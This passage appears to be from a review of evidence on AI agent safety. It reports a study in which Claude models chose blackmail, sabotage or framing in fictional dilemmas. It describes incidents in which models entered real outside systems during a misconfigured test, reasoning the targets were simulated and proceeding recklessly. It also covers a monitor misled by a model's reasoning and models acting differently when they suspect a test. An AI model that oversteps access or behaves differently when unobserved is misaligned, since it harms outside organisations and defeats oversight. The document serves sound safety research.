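An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system with a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. Guarantees from runtime monitoring covered only single steps or short sequences.

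Guarantees for single steps weaken quickly over a long task. By the same (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation as for world models, a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate per action guarantees only a 13.5% chance that 2,000 actions are all safe. To guarantee 99% for the whole task this way, developers would have to limit the failure rate per action to about one in 200,000. To establish that limit with the zero-failure bound, they would need about 600,000 independent actions without a failure, but the actions in one task depend on each other.

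Specifying safe behaviour is also difficult. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. In another study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings, including this one, their lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies.

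### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they rely on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several sets of training data.

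| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons for the good behaviour | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

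Training on similar dilemmas improved the test result but not the results of separate automated audits of a wider range of behaviour. The advice data improved both, even though in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

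In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

A low failure rate on new dilemmas of the same kind can support a valid statistical bound for such dilemmas. But developers use the test mainly to judge how the model behaves elsewhere, and training on similar cases makes the test a less reliable sign of that behavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

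The audits are better evidence of generalization because they differ from the training data, but they also cover a limited set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's 0% score on the dilemmas does not guarantee safety in all possible situations.

### A simulation connected to the internet

A test can also rest on a false assumption about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four such cases. Claude models had to find hidden information in a fictional computer network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they entered real systems belonging to outside organisations.

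Such a test is safe if its environment is isolated, because then nothing the model does there can harm outsiders, however it behaves. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. Once the environment was connected to the outside, the argument from isolation no longer applied and gave no protection.

In its first account, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. The September assessment added a fourth incident and revised this explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

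In experiments with Claude Mythos 5, researchers showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from its incident without the context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Adding clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. The researchers reran parts of the incident with different information.

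| Information added | Reruns in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction to the model that access was prohibited | 0% |

A failure rate measured with the notice in place would have greatly underestimated the rate in the same situation without it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the situation was simulated or real.

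A monitor can pick up the same false assumption from the reasoning it reads. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's written reasoning, because that reasoning described the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when it wasn't shown the reasoning.

### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. The two newer models took such actions only when they correctly said that the environment was simulated.

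These rates come from tests in which an automated auditor actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in deployment, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The results do show that harmful behaviour can depend on whether the model thinks it is in a test.

Suppose a model fails at a rate of f₁ when it thinks it is in a test and f₀ when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises a share t of tests, and mistakes a share s of real situations for tests, then

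*failure rate in tests = t·f₁ + (1 − t)·f₀,*

*failure rate in deployment = s·f₁ + (1 − s)·f₀.*

A model that behaves better in tests might have f₁ = 0 and f₀ = 5%. If it recognises 95% of tests and never mistakes a real situation for one, its failure rate is 0.25% in tests and 5% in deployment. If a model behaves worse when it takes a situation for a test, tests overstate its failure rate in deployment. With f₁ = 30%, f₀ = 0 and the same t, the model fails 28.5% of the time in tests and, if it mistakes 1% of real situations for tests, 0.3% of the time in deployment.

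More tests of the same kind would measure the failure rate in testing more precisely but wouldn't reveal the rate in deployment. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction also fails, because it requires test and deployment prompts to be exchangeable. Even if the prompts look alike to the developers, the model may detect a difference and respond to it.

Developers would need to know how the model interprets each situation, but its own statements are imperfect evidence of this. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic points out that many training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when uncertain.
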